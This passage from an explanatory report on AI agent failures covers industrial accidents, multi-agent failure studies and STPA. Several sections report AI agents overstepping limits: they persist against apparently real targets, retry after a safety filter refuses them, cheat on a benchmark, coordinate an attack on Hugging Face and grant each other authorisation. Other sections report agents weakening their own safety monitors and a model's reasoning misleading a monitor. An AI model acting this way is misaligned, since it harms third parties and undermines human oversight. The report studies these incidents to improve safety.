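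Better evidence that a model's disposition matters comes from its training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible. On those tasks, it earned a reward only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers that decision a mistake.

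In a later experiment, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 10 is the worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both models faced the same simulated situations, so the difference can't be due to the premise or the instructions. The scale measures how a model reasons, but not how often it causes harm.

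According to the website StudioMeyer, OpenAI reported that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a barrier such as a sandbox, whereas a newer one often kept trying. Developers can't simply train away this persistence, because many obstacles in ordinary work are breakdowns that the user would like the agent to get past.

The false premise explains why the exercises could reach real systems, and the impossible tasks explain why the models looked elsewhere. Neither explains why Mythos 5 went ahead just as often after acknowledging that its target might be real. That is the strongest evidence for a disposition, but it comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and AI models graded most of the results. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside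 the period of the incidents.

### When the obstacle is a safeguard

When a filter refuses an action, the agent may look for a way around the filter. Anthropic tested this with the filter in Claude Code, its coding product. The filter checks proposed actions before they run and tells the agent why it refused one. It would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. After a refusal, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which the filter also refused.

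Anthropic expects the filter would still have stopped Mythos 5, because the model's variations were simple and three refusals in a row bring in the user. It bases this on a limited number of reruns, and a more inventive agent might get past the filter. The figure for the internal research model is low for a different reason: its actions looked like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which the filter had instructions to allow.

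Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads records after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers left only the messages, commands and results in the records, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would have hidden the internal research model's attack, which the monitor caught only because that model had described the harm in its reasoning.

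## Failures that arise between agents and other automated systems

The monitor that missed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions wasn't broken, but the model's reasoning misled it.

A similar failure could occur between the storage agent and an ordinary backup program. Suppose the agent lists a volume as unused at 2:00. At 2:05 the backup program needs space, copies the payroll onto that volume and detaches it. At 2:10 the agent deletes the volume. An engineer who tested either program alone would find nothing wrong, because the agent's list was correct at 2:00 and the volume was still free when the backup program chose it.

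### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that they should be expected in any system with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that events follow one another quickly and with little slack, so nobody can pause the process to work out what is happening.

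A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem such as a room-booking error can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its designers can foresee how it might fail and prepare for that. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices add parts, and therefore new ways for parts to interact.

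The theory is hard to test because neither condition has an agreed scale and Perrow placed industries by judgment. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control objected that these systems are also complex and tightly coupled, yet have few serious accidents. Perrow's conditions are therefore more useful for deciding where to look for trouble than for predicting how often accidents will happen. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, and this conclusion doesn't depend on how the dispute is resolved.

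### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and many other Amazon services depend on it. On the night of 19 October 2025, its main address in Northern Virginia stopped working. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that maintains DNS records, the directory entries that translate a service's name into the network addresses of its machines.

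Two kinds of program share that job. A Planner regularly writes a new plan stating which machines should receive traffic. Three Enactors, which run independently in separate zones, each pick up the latest plan and apply it to one directory entry after another. They are ordinary programs that follow fixed rules. Shortly before midnight, they did the following:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
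2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans, applied it quickly to every entry, and started a clean-up process to delete plans much older than its own.
4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was no longer true.
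5. The clean-up process deleted the old plan because it was many generations out of date. That plan was now in use, so every address in the entry disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

AWS calls the cause a "latent race condition", a defect that appears only when events happen in a certain order. Each program still followed its instructions, and the clean-up process deleted the kind of plan it was meant to delete. The defect was in the system-wide assumption that an Enactor would finish before its check went out of date. The storage agent relies on the same assumption when it deletes at 2:10 what it listed at 2:00.

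AWS ran several Enactors to make the system more resilient. The race could not have happened with only one, so the outage is a good example of the danger Perrow saw in safety devices.

Engineers had DynamoDB working again in just under three hours, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14. EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and renews it with a check every few minutes. The check depends on DynamoDB, so leases ran out while it was down. When DynamoDB came back, EC2's management software tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, but they eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the software. All the leases were in place by 5:28 a.m.

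The recovery left EC2 with a backlog of network settings to send out, so new virtual machines started before their settings arrived. The load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, removed the new machines when tests showed they were unreachable, then put them back when the next test succeeded. The extra load slowed the tests, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service, including some healthy machines. Engineers restored the capacity at 9:36 by turning off the failover.

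A smaller failure that night affected AWS's customer support website. AWS had designed the site to bypass a system holding account information if requests to that system failed. Instead, the system returned invalid answers, and the website locked out legitimate customers. The agents in Kraishan's experiment were similarly vulnerable to plausible wrong values.

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and a better way to slow incoming work when queues grow long. These two changes leave the system as complex as before but loosen the coupling, which gives engineers more time to respond when something unexpected happens.

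### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, automated systems at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made decisions faster than the people in charge could keep up with. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the account of the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Its servers still held the code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012 a technician mistakenly installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that switch set, the eighth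 server started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it had no working counter.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send this information to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

This accident began with a simple mistake that a second technician might have caught, rather than with sound parts failing together, but it belongs here because of how the systems were coupled. Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned Power Peg, all before the open. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw huge positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool didn't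 show limits, raise alarms or stop orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. In control terms, their process model was wrong, and the router carried out many thousands of trades while they tested their guess. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for responding to such incidents and lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. With such guidance, the staff could have stopped the losses before they understood the cause.

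Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### Failures in teams of agents

The programs at Amazon and Knight could exchange only what their programmers had planned for. AI agents exchange ordinary text, so one agent can pass another a guess, an instruction or a false excuse. This makes teams of agents more complex in Perrow's sense, even when each agent is simple to set up.

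*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known catalogue of failures in teams of AI agents. The researchers worked with expert annotators to analyse about 150 runs closely, and from the failures they saw they derived 14 failure modes in three groups. An AI judge then used this taxonomy to label 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks for building such teams.

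| Group | Share of labelled failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores the task's requirements, repeats finished steps or doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or drifts off the task |
| Verification | 23.5% | The team stops too early, or its check is missing or wrong |

A second chart in the paper gives different shares, so the decimals aren't reliable. Most of the runs also used models from the time of GPT-4, and today's agents may fail in different proportions. Still, failures between agents account for only about a third of the total. Much of what goes wrong in a team isn't due to teamwork, since a single agent can also repeat a step or stop too early.

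Later studies concentrate on how agents affect each other. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed tasks such as medical questions, coding and finance over several rounds. Many failures emerged only after the agents had seen each other's answers, when a group settled too early or a correct minority gave way. Isolated mistakes in the first round were not the main problem. Such a group would mislead anyone who counted each agreeing agent as independent evidence.

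Some failures of agent teams don't fit the original list of 14 modes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three failures to that list, and two fit clearly. In one, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, later agents accepted thin evidence from earlier ones and produced a confident probability. In the third failure, the agents drifted toward a midpoint between their estimates, and no single mode described this well.

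Failures change most when agents work for different people or organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private documents, its own permissions and its own client. The scenarios included legal work, customer service and price negotiations, and the models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper sorted the failures into 20 modes. Some, such as two parties filing conflicting records of the same deal, hardly arise when all the agents share one workspace.

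Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in any of these runs of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted statements about documents and systems without checking them. One agent reported that it had no web access because its built-in browser was off, although it could have fetched pages another way. When other agents accept a false report like this, no agent tries again. In another run, an agent preparing an antitrust document wrote that an expert's report had not been provided, although another agent, which it had never contacted, had the report.

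Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the software that connects the agents does the checking. They built the scenarios to expose failures, so the runs don't measure how common these failures are in business. But no re-checking occurred across several current models and harnesses, which is hard to explain by an unlucky choice of tasks.

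### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately, but within days hundreds of them were jointly attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two employees of the AI safety organisation METR and a researcher from another, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

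The agents shared an internal service from which they could install software. Nobody had intended it to connect them, but agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. According to METR, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined in.

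The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the benchmark scored them. Most had already cheated to get the secret text that counted as the answer. Some had read the benchmark's public documentation and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent got its answer. This belief spread across the board, but it was wrong. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

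Sharing let the agents use discoveries made in other runs. When one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face and another confirmed it on the board, hundreds dropped other work to build on the result. Sharing also let them divide the labour. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents that received them often delegated parts to others.

Some agents also took risks for the group. An agent working alone would lose everything if it wrecked its own task to see what happened, but on the board the result could help hundreds of others. Recruiters sought out agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a similar agent working alone probably would not have reached, even in a very long run.

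Agents also gave each other permission. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that its next action would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. If the agents had been running separately, the first would not have received that order.

The group was less effective than its size suggests. Agents duplicated work and blocked each other. They never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied. METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Some agents declined to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

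Individual parts also failed. OpenAI acknowledges that its models tended to cheat and to persist with hopeless tasks, that the shared service had security flaws, and that monitoring used elsewhere in the company was not running on these tests. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not understand what that meant. They rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board, because the impossible tasks and the shared service remained.

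The counts of agents and messages are more certain than the explanation of motives. Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model. METR caught its AI analysts making mistakes and expects it missed others.

### How far an error spreads

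A simple model from the study of epidemics helps to show when a shared error fades and when it takes over. Suppose each agent that accepts an error passes it on to *R* further agents on average. If one agent starts with the error, the expected number of newly affected agents in round *g* is *Rᵍ*, and the expected total up to then is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *Rᵍ*

If *R* is below 1, this sum never exceeds 1/(1 − *R*), and the error dies out. If *R* is above 1, the sum grows without limit.

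| *R* | Newly affected in round 10 | Total after round 10 | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 18.5 | No limit |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,047 | No limit |

These are averages, so an error can die out by chance even when *R* is above 1. With *R* at 2, this happens about one time in five if the number of agents that each agent passes the error to follows a Poisson distribution.

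*R* depends on how many agents read a message and how readily they believe it. If *n* agents read each message and each accepts the error with probability *q*, then

*R* = *nq*

The error dies out only if *q*, the chance that a reader accepts it, is below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of readers. With five readers, each must reject it more than 80% of the time. On a board that 1,200 agents read, fewer than one in 1,200 could accept it, so careful reading gives little protection when every agent reads every post.

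Agents may not read carefully. In the runs that Wang and colleagues traced, they seldom acted on contrary evidence. So suppose, as a rough guess, that an agent rejects one in ten of the errors it receives. If each agent passes its work to one other, then *R*, the average number of agents that accept an error from each agent that has it, is 0.9, and an error affects ten agents on average. If each agent passes its work to two others, *R* is 1.8, and the error reaches more agents at each step, on average.

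The model leaves out a good deal:

- **Limited numbers.** A real group runs out of agents to affect. Once over 90% of the active agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, few were left to recruit.
- **Unequal influence.** A coordinator that sends hundreds of assignments spreads an error much further than an agent nobody reads, and an average hides this.
- **Shared causes.** Copies of one model can make the same mistake independently, so an error may turn up in many places without anyone passing it on.
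- **Changing belief.** An agent may accept a claim more readily after several others repeat it, which raises *q* as the error spreads. Corrections can spread too, which lowers it.
- **Size of the harm.** The model counts agents, but one agent that deletes the finance records does more damage than a thousand that repeat a wrong date.

It also leaves out how long each round takes. With *R* at 2 and one round a day, an engineer who reads the messages every morning would find the error while only a few agents had it. With one round a minute, the error would reach about 2,000 agents in ten minutes.

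## Why these failures are hard to explain afterwards

An engineer who stops an error from spreading still has to explain it. Suppose the finance team finds its volume missing and asks what happened. The storage agent's log shows the delete command and everything that came before it, and the engineer has four things to find out:

- **Where the error began.** This might be the step where the agent adopted its 60-day rule.
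- **Which step decided the outcome.** It might be a later one, such as skipping the owner's label.
- **What made the model choose that step.** The agent could have misread something, or followed an instruction too literally.
- **Whether it would happen again.** The same agent, given the same volumes, might delete the finance records every night or once in a hundred nights.

A careful reader can try to find where the error began using only the log. The rest of the explanation depends on what would have happened under other conditions, which logs don't record.

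### Finding the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues used runs with human labels to build Traverse, a test of whether AI models can find the first mistake in a run. It contains 1,423 runs, of which 885 failed. Six models received the full log of each run and a definition of a mistake, and had to give the number of the earliest wrong step. The table shows how often they named exactly the right step in the failed runs.

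| Judge | Coding | Terminal | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

No judge found the first mistake in more than a third of the coding or terminal runs. The science scores are higher, but they come from only 38 failed runs, which averaged about 12 steps.

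GPT-5.5's answer was within three steps of the first mistake in 48.7% of the failed coding runs, and its average miss was about seven steps. In a run of 28 steps, an engineer who searched seven steps in each direction would read about half the log. People sometimes disagree about which mistake came first, so no judge could score 100%, but their disagreements are much too small to explain scores this low. Stronger models released since then may do better.

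Rahman and colleagues conclude that models find it easier to tell whether a run failed than where. They measure this with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged runs that really failed) with recall *R* (the share of failed runs that the judge flagged):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The best F1 scores were 69.9% for coding, 88.2% for the terminal and 80.0% for science. Only the science score is much higher than a judge would get by calling every run a failure without reading it. In the test, 51% of the coding runs had failed, so such a judge would have a precision of 51%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67.5% on them. Its F1 would be 85.7% on the terminal runs and 54% on the science runs.

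The judges also make different kinds of error. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the failed coding runs. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of them, but 39% of the coding runs it flagged had not failed. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models label individual steps and found that they leaned towards calling steps correct. A company that uses such a judge to sort its logs needs to know whether it tends to miss failures or raise false alarms, because a clean verdict from a judge that misses most failures is weak evidence that a run succeeded.

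### A small model trained to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own model, Scout, which has only 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,904 labelled runs, they gave Gemini 3 Flash the correct labels and had it explain why each step was right or wrong. They first trained Scout on these explanations, then had it write its own analyses and rewarded those that matched the labels.

The reward had to be designed with care because most steps in a run are correct. Let *R*₁ be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and *R*₂ the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. If the reward were the average of the two, Scout could label every step correct and still earn 0.5 without finding a single mistake. The researchers multiplied the two shares, so this strategy earns nothing for the steps. For a failed run, the full reward was

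*r* = 0.7 × *R*₁*R*₂ + 0.3 × *v*

where *v* is 1 if Scout's overall verdict on the run is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term gives Scout something to learn from before it can find any mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located mistakes better than the much larger judges. It could also locate mistakes in the science runs, although it had trained only on coding and terminal runs. The researchers then used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task and counted how often the chosen attempt had succeeded.

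| | Terminal tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Attempt chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Attempt chosen by Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Attempt chosen by Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Choosing with Scout raised success on science tasks from 50.1% to 53.2%. Scout beat the next-best judge by about five of the 89 terminal tasks and three of the 500 coding tasks. It may do better on terminal tasks because most of its training runs came from the terminal.

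These results show that a small, cheap model can be useful, but choosing an attempt is easier than explaining a failure. A judge can pick the right attempt without identifying which step made the others fail. The method also requires attempts that can be discarded. A company can let an agent write five versions of a program and keep the best, but it can't let the storage agent delete several sets of volumes and then choose which deletion to keep.

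### Failures without a turning point

Human annotators marked no first mistake in 43% of the failed runs, so even a perfect judge could not find one in every run. The share was 50% in coding tasks, 43% in terminal tasks and 28% in science tasks. Rahman and colleagues call these gradual failures "diffuse".

The storage agent could fail this way. It might look up the owners of only some volumes to save time, treat a vague label as a sign of disuse, and stop searching for recent activity after one empty result. Together, these choices would put the finance volume on the list. But each is defensible on the evidence at that point, so an annotator who follows the definition would mark none of them.

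Fan and colleagues also argue that failures come from an accumulation of local mistakes. Annotators labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful. In the four groups of tasks, between 32% and 65% of the steps in failed runs were labelled harmful, compared with 4% to 14% in successful runs. But the annotators had to label as harmful every step that depended on an earlier mistake, until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. One early mistake can therefore produce a long series of harmful labels, so the percentages don't show that the failures had many separate causes. The runs in which annotators looked for a first mistake and found none are better evidence of accumulation, although some of those may have started with a false result from a tool.

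### Which step decided the outcome

The decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure, is often not a single step. Suppose the storage agent loses the finance records only if it applies the 60-day rule (*A*), ignores the owner's label (*B*) and makes no copy before deleting (*C*):

failure = *A* and *B* and *C*

Correcting any one of these saves the records, so all three are decisive. Now suppose that the agent has two independent reasons to delete the volume, because nobody has used it for 60 days (*A*) and because it has wrongly concluded that the owner left the company (*D*):

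failure = *A* or *D*

Correcting only one of them changes nothing, so neither is decisive, even though correcting both would save the records.

Real runs contain both patterns. *DoVer* (2025), which presents a method for debugging teams of agents, reports that several changes could each repair the same failed task. Of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues traced, 34 had a second, independent fault that also led to the failure, so correcting only the earliest fault might not have been enough.

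The decisive step can also differ from the step where the error began. Wang and colleagues placed the origin before the labelled decisive step in 37 of 88 runs, and the median gap in those runs was three steps. The two were within one step of each other in 66% of the short runs but only 45% of the long ones. An engineer who repairs only the decisive step may leave the wrong assumption in the plan, where it can cause a different failure the next night.

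Naming the type of failure does not explain how it began either. Wang and colleagues labeled 44 runs "incorrect verification", but the failures had five kinds of origin. In 16 runs an agent had made a wrong decision, and in another 16 it had fabricated something. The rest began with garbled handoffs, misread observations or defective instructions. To catch these errors, the checks would have had to examine different things, such as the source of a claimed fact or whether the team was working on the right task.

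*DoVer* treats any explanation drawn from a log as an untested hypothesis. Its method changes a message or a plan in the recorded run, continues from there and checks whether the task now succeeds or at least gets further. This is much better evidence than a reading of the log, but engineers also need to repeat the run without the change. If an agent solves a task in 30% of attempts without a correction, one success after a correction could easily be luck. The method also requires an environment that engineers can reset, which rules out many live systems.

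### Answers that no agent wrote

Investigators sometimes blame an agent for something the harness did. Wang and colleagues found an example in the system where a content filter cut off the coordinating agent after rejecting a routine request to update a record of the team's progress. The harness, the script running the experiment, then usually printed a final answer itself.

A text search found this crash in 26 of the system's 58 failed runs, or 45%, and an invented answer in 25 of them. It found no such crash in 126 runs of another system. The search matched fixed wording in the logs, so the count doesn't depend on an AI annotator's judgment.

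People had already labelled each of these runs with the agent responsible for the failure. In the 25 runs with an invented answer, they blamed the coordinator in 4 and another agent, usually the one that browsed the web, in 21. Those labels could be right, since the browsing agent may have caused the run to go wrong before the crash. But a method that learns to reproduce them will learn to attribute to an agent an answer the harness printed, and will score well for it. An investigator can avoid part of this problem by checking how the run ended and which program produced the final output before judging any of the agents' decisions.

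### Why a confession is not evidence

When someone asks an agent why it did something, as PocketOS's founder did after the deletion, the model writes its explanation from whatever is in its context. Another model given the same log and question could write an equally convincing account of a decision it never made.

A model's account of why it took an action may be right, but nothing in how the model produces it guarantees that it matches what led to the action. Details don't make the account more reliable if they all come from the log. The harness may also have shortened the context since the action, so the model may be explaining a summary of what happened instead of the full record. An apology doesn't make the account more reliable either, because a model is likely to apologize when accused.

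Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted is more useful, because it could have influenced the action. It can still mislead. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5, the model's stated belief about its target changed but its behaviour did not. Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, which could make it harder to know what the model is thinking or doing.

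Engineers can still use an agent's explanation to decide what to test. Suppose the storage agent says it deleted the finance volume because the volume had no owner. An engineer can restore the recorded context to just before the deletion and run the agent many times with a simulated delete command, both with the finance team listed as the owner and with no owner listed. If the agent deletes the volume equally often in both cases, the missing owner was not the reason.

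### Would it happen again?

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same agent can behave differently in the same situation. If the storage agent always applies its 60-day rule, nearly every rerun will delete the finance volume and the engineer will find the problem quickly. But if it misreads a label on one night in a hundred, a year of nightly runs has a 97% chance of including at least one such failure, while 20 reruns have only an 18% chance of reproducing it.

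These figures come from the formula for independent errors, applied to reruns instead of steps. If *n* reruns are all clean, an engineer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1% at that confidence therefore takes about 300 clean reruns, and they have to reproduce the original conditions, including the model's version and the state of the company's storage that night.

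Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how much of AI models' error is erratic in this way. They had models attempt the same tasks repeatedly and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the part that remains when the results are averaged over many attempts, and variance is the scatter around that average. Their measure, incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

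incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The paper concludes that capable AI systems may misbehave unpredictably, causing failures resembling industrial accidents, more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal.

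One objection is that incoherence can rise simply because a model improves. Take a task with only two results, success (0) and failure (1), and a model that fails with probability *q*. The average result is *q*, so bias² is *q*² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*). They add up to *q*, and the incoherence is

*q*(1 − *q*) / *q* = 1 − *q*

A model that fails half the time has an incoherence of 50%, and one that fails a tenth of the time has an incoherence of 90%. The model that fails less often is therefore the more "incoherent" one. This effect might account for some of the results for larger models. It explains the result for longer reasoning less easily, because models tend to reason longest about problems they often get wrong.

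Another objection is that a high incoherence score doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a goal, behind the failures. Suppose a model evades oversight whenever it sees a good opportunity, and it sees one in a fifth of its runs. By the same formula its incoherence is 80%, even though every evasion follows the same tendency. The score does show that an outcome is hard to predict from one run to the next, which matters a great deal to an engineer planning reruns.

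### An unresolved case at OpenAI

In early October 2026, agents doing routine coding work at OpenAI weakened monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour by AI models. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the company was still trying to determine whether this happened because the models were overzealous in following instructions or because they had a tendency to evade monitoring.

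OpenAI knew what the agents had done and could read the logs, but the same action fits two explanations. An agent may weaken a monitor because it takes an instruction too literally and the monitor seems to be in the way, or because it is inclined to avoid oversight and uses the instruction as an excuse.

The explanations do lead to different predictions about other runs. If the agents were only being too literal, they should remove a component that conflicts with an instruction about as often when it monitors them as when it does something unrelated to oversight, such as recording how long a program takes. If they tend to avoid oversight, they should remove monitors more often. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same coding tasks and varying which kind of component conflicts with the instructions.

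Such a test needs many runs if the behaviour is rare. Researchers would need about 200 runs with each kind of component to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between removal rates of 10% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 1% and 2%, they would need about 2,300 with each kind. A clear difference would be good evidence of a tendency, but it would not prove that this tendency caused the October incidents.

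What OpenAI should fix depends on whether the agent read its instructions too literally or was looking for a reason to avoid monitoring. Clearer instructions might be enough for an overly literal agent, but an agent looking for a reason could find one in the new instructions too.

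## Finding unsafe decisions by mapping the control loops

OpenAI could not say why its agents had weakened monitoring software, but engineers can prevent this kind of failure without knowing an agent's reasons. The agents had commands that could change software meant to monitor AI models, and engineers can look for such commands before any agent runs. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a methodical way to find them. Analysts list the outcomes they want to avoid, diagram who controls what, and check every command for circumstances in which it would be dangerous.

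Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four stages. The main example in their handbook is an airliner's automatic brakes, but the stages are the same whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent issues the commands. An analysis can begin with just one controller, one command and one process, so the map of a small system fits on a sheet of paper.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as an injury, a data leak or a wasted budget. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind that might carry radioactive material to a city, but they can control whether the plant releases any. So the release is the hazard, and deaths in the city are the loss.

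The company that runs the storage agent wants to avoid losing data it needs and paying for disk space nobody uses. Each loss has a hazard:

- H1: No restorable copy exists of data that its owner has not given up.
- H2: A volume that its owner has given up stays in the account for more than a month.

A missing copy of the finance records does no harm until somebody asks for the records, which may not happen for three months. The company can't control when somebody asks, but it can make sure a copy exists. Without H2 on the list, the best design would be an agent that never deletes anything.

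Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should name a component. "The agent misreads a label" is a possible cause of H1 rather than a hazard, and an analyst who started there could overlook the other causes. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint, so H1 becomes "all data that its owner has not given up must have a restorable copy". They can also add a constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway. Here, the company would have to discover the loss while it could still rebuild the data from other records, as PocketOS's customers did using their payment histories.

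### Who controls what

The next stage is to draw a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls. Downward arrows are control actions, and upward arrows are feedback. The diagram shows who can command what, regardless of which cables or networks carry the commands. An arrow doesn't mean that a command will be obeyed or that feedback will be accurate.

For the storage agent, the diagram contains these control loops:

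| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Scheduler, harness and agent | Writes the task, sets permissions, switches the scheduler on or off | A chat summary after each run |
| Harness | Agent | Carries out or refuses commands, ends the run | The agent's commands and the provider's replies |
| Agent | Storage | Deletes volumes | Dates, labels, owners and confirmations of deletions |
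| Data owners | Their own volumes | Attach a volume, read it, write to it | The contents of the volume |

To find missing feedback, analysts start with each controller's responsibilities and work out what information it needs to meet them. An airliner's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheels' speed to detect one. The storage agent is supposed to delete only volumes that their owners have given up, so it needs to know whether the owners still want them. The date a volume was last attached is poor evidence of that, and the map has no arrow from the owners to the agent.

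The engineer has a similar problem. Somebody has to stop a harmful run, but the engineer gets feedback only after the run has ended. Drawing the diagram has exposed two weaknesses before anyone has considered specific failures.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Analysts then look for circumstances in which each control action would lead to a hazard. The hazard can come from not giving the action, from giving it, from giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or from stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. The table applies this to two of the control actions.

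| | Agent deletes a volume | Engineer switches off the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The owner has given the volume up (H2) | The agent's rule selects data that owners still want (H1) |
| Given | The volume holds the only copy of data its owner still wants (H1) | The agent is working as intended (H2) |
| Wrong time or order | Another program has started using the volume, or its copy is unfinished (H1) | The agent has already deleted the data (H1) |
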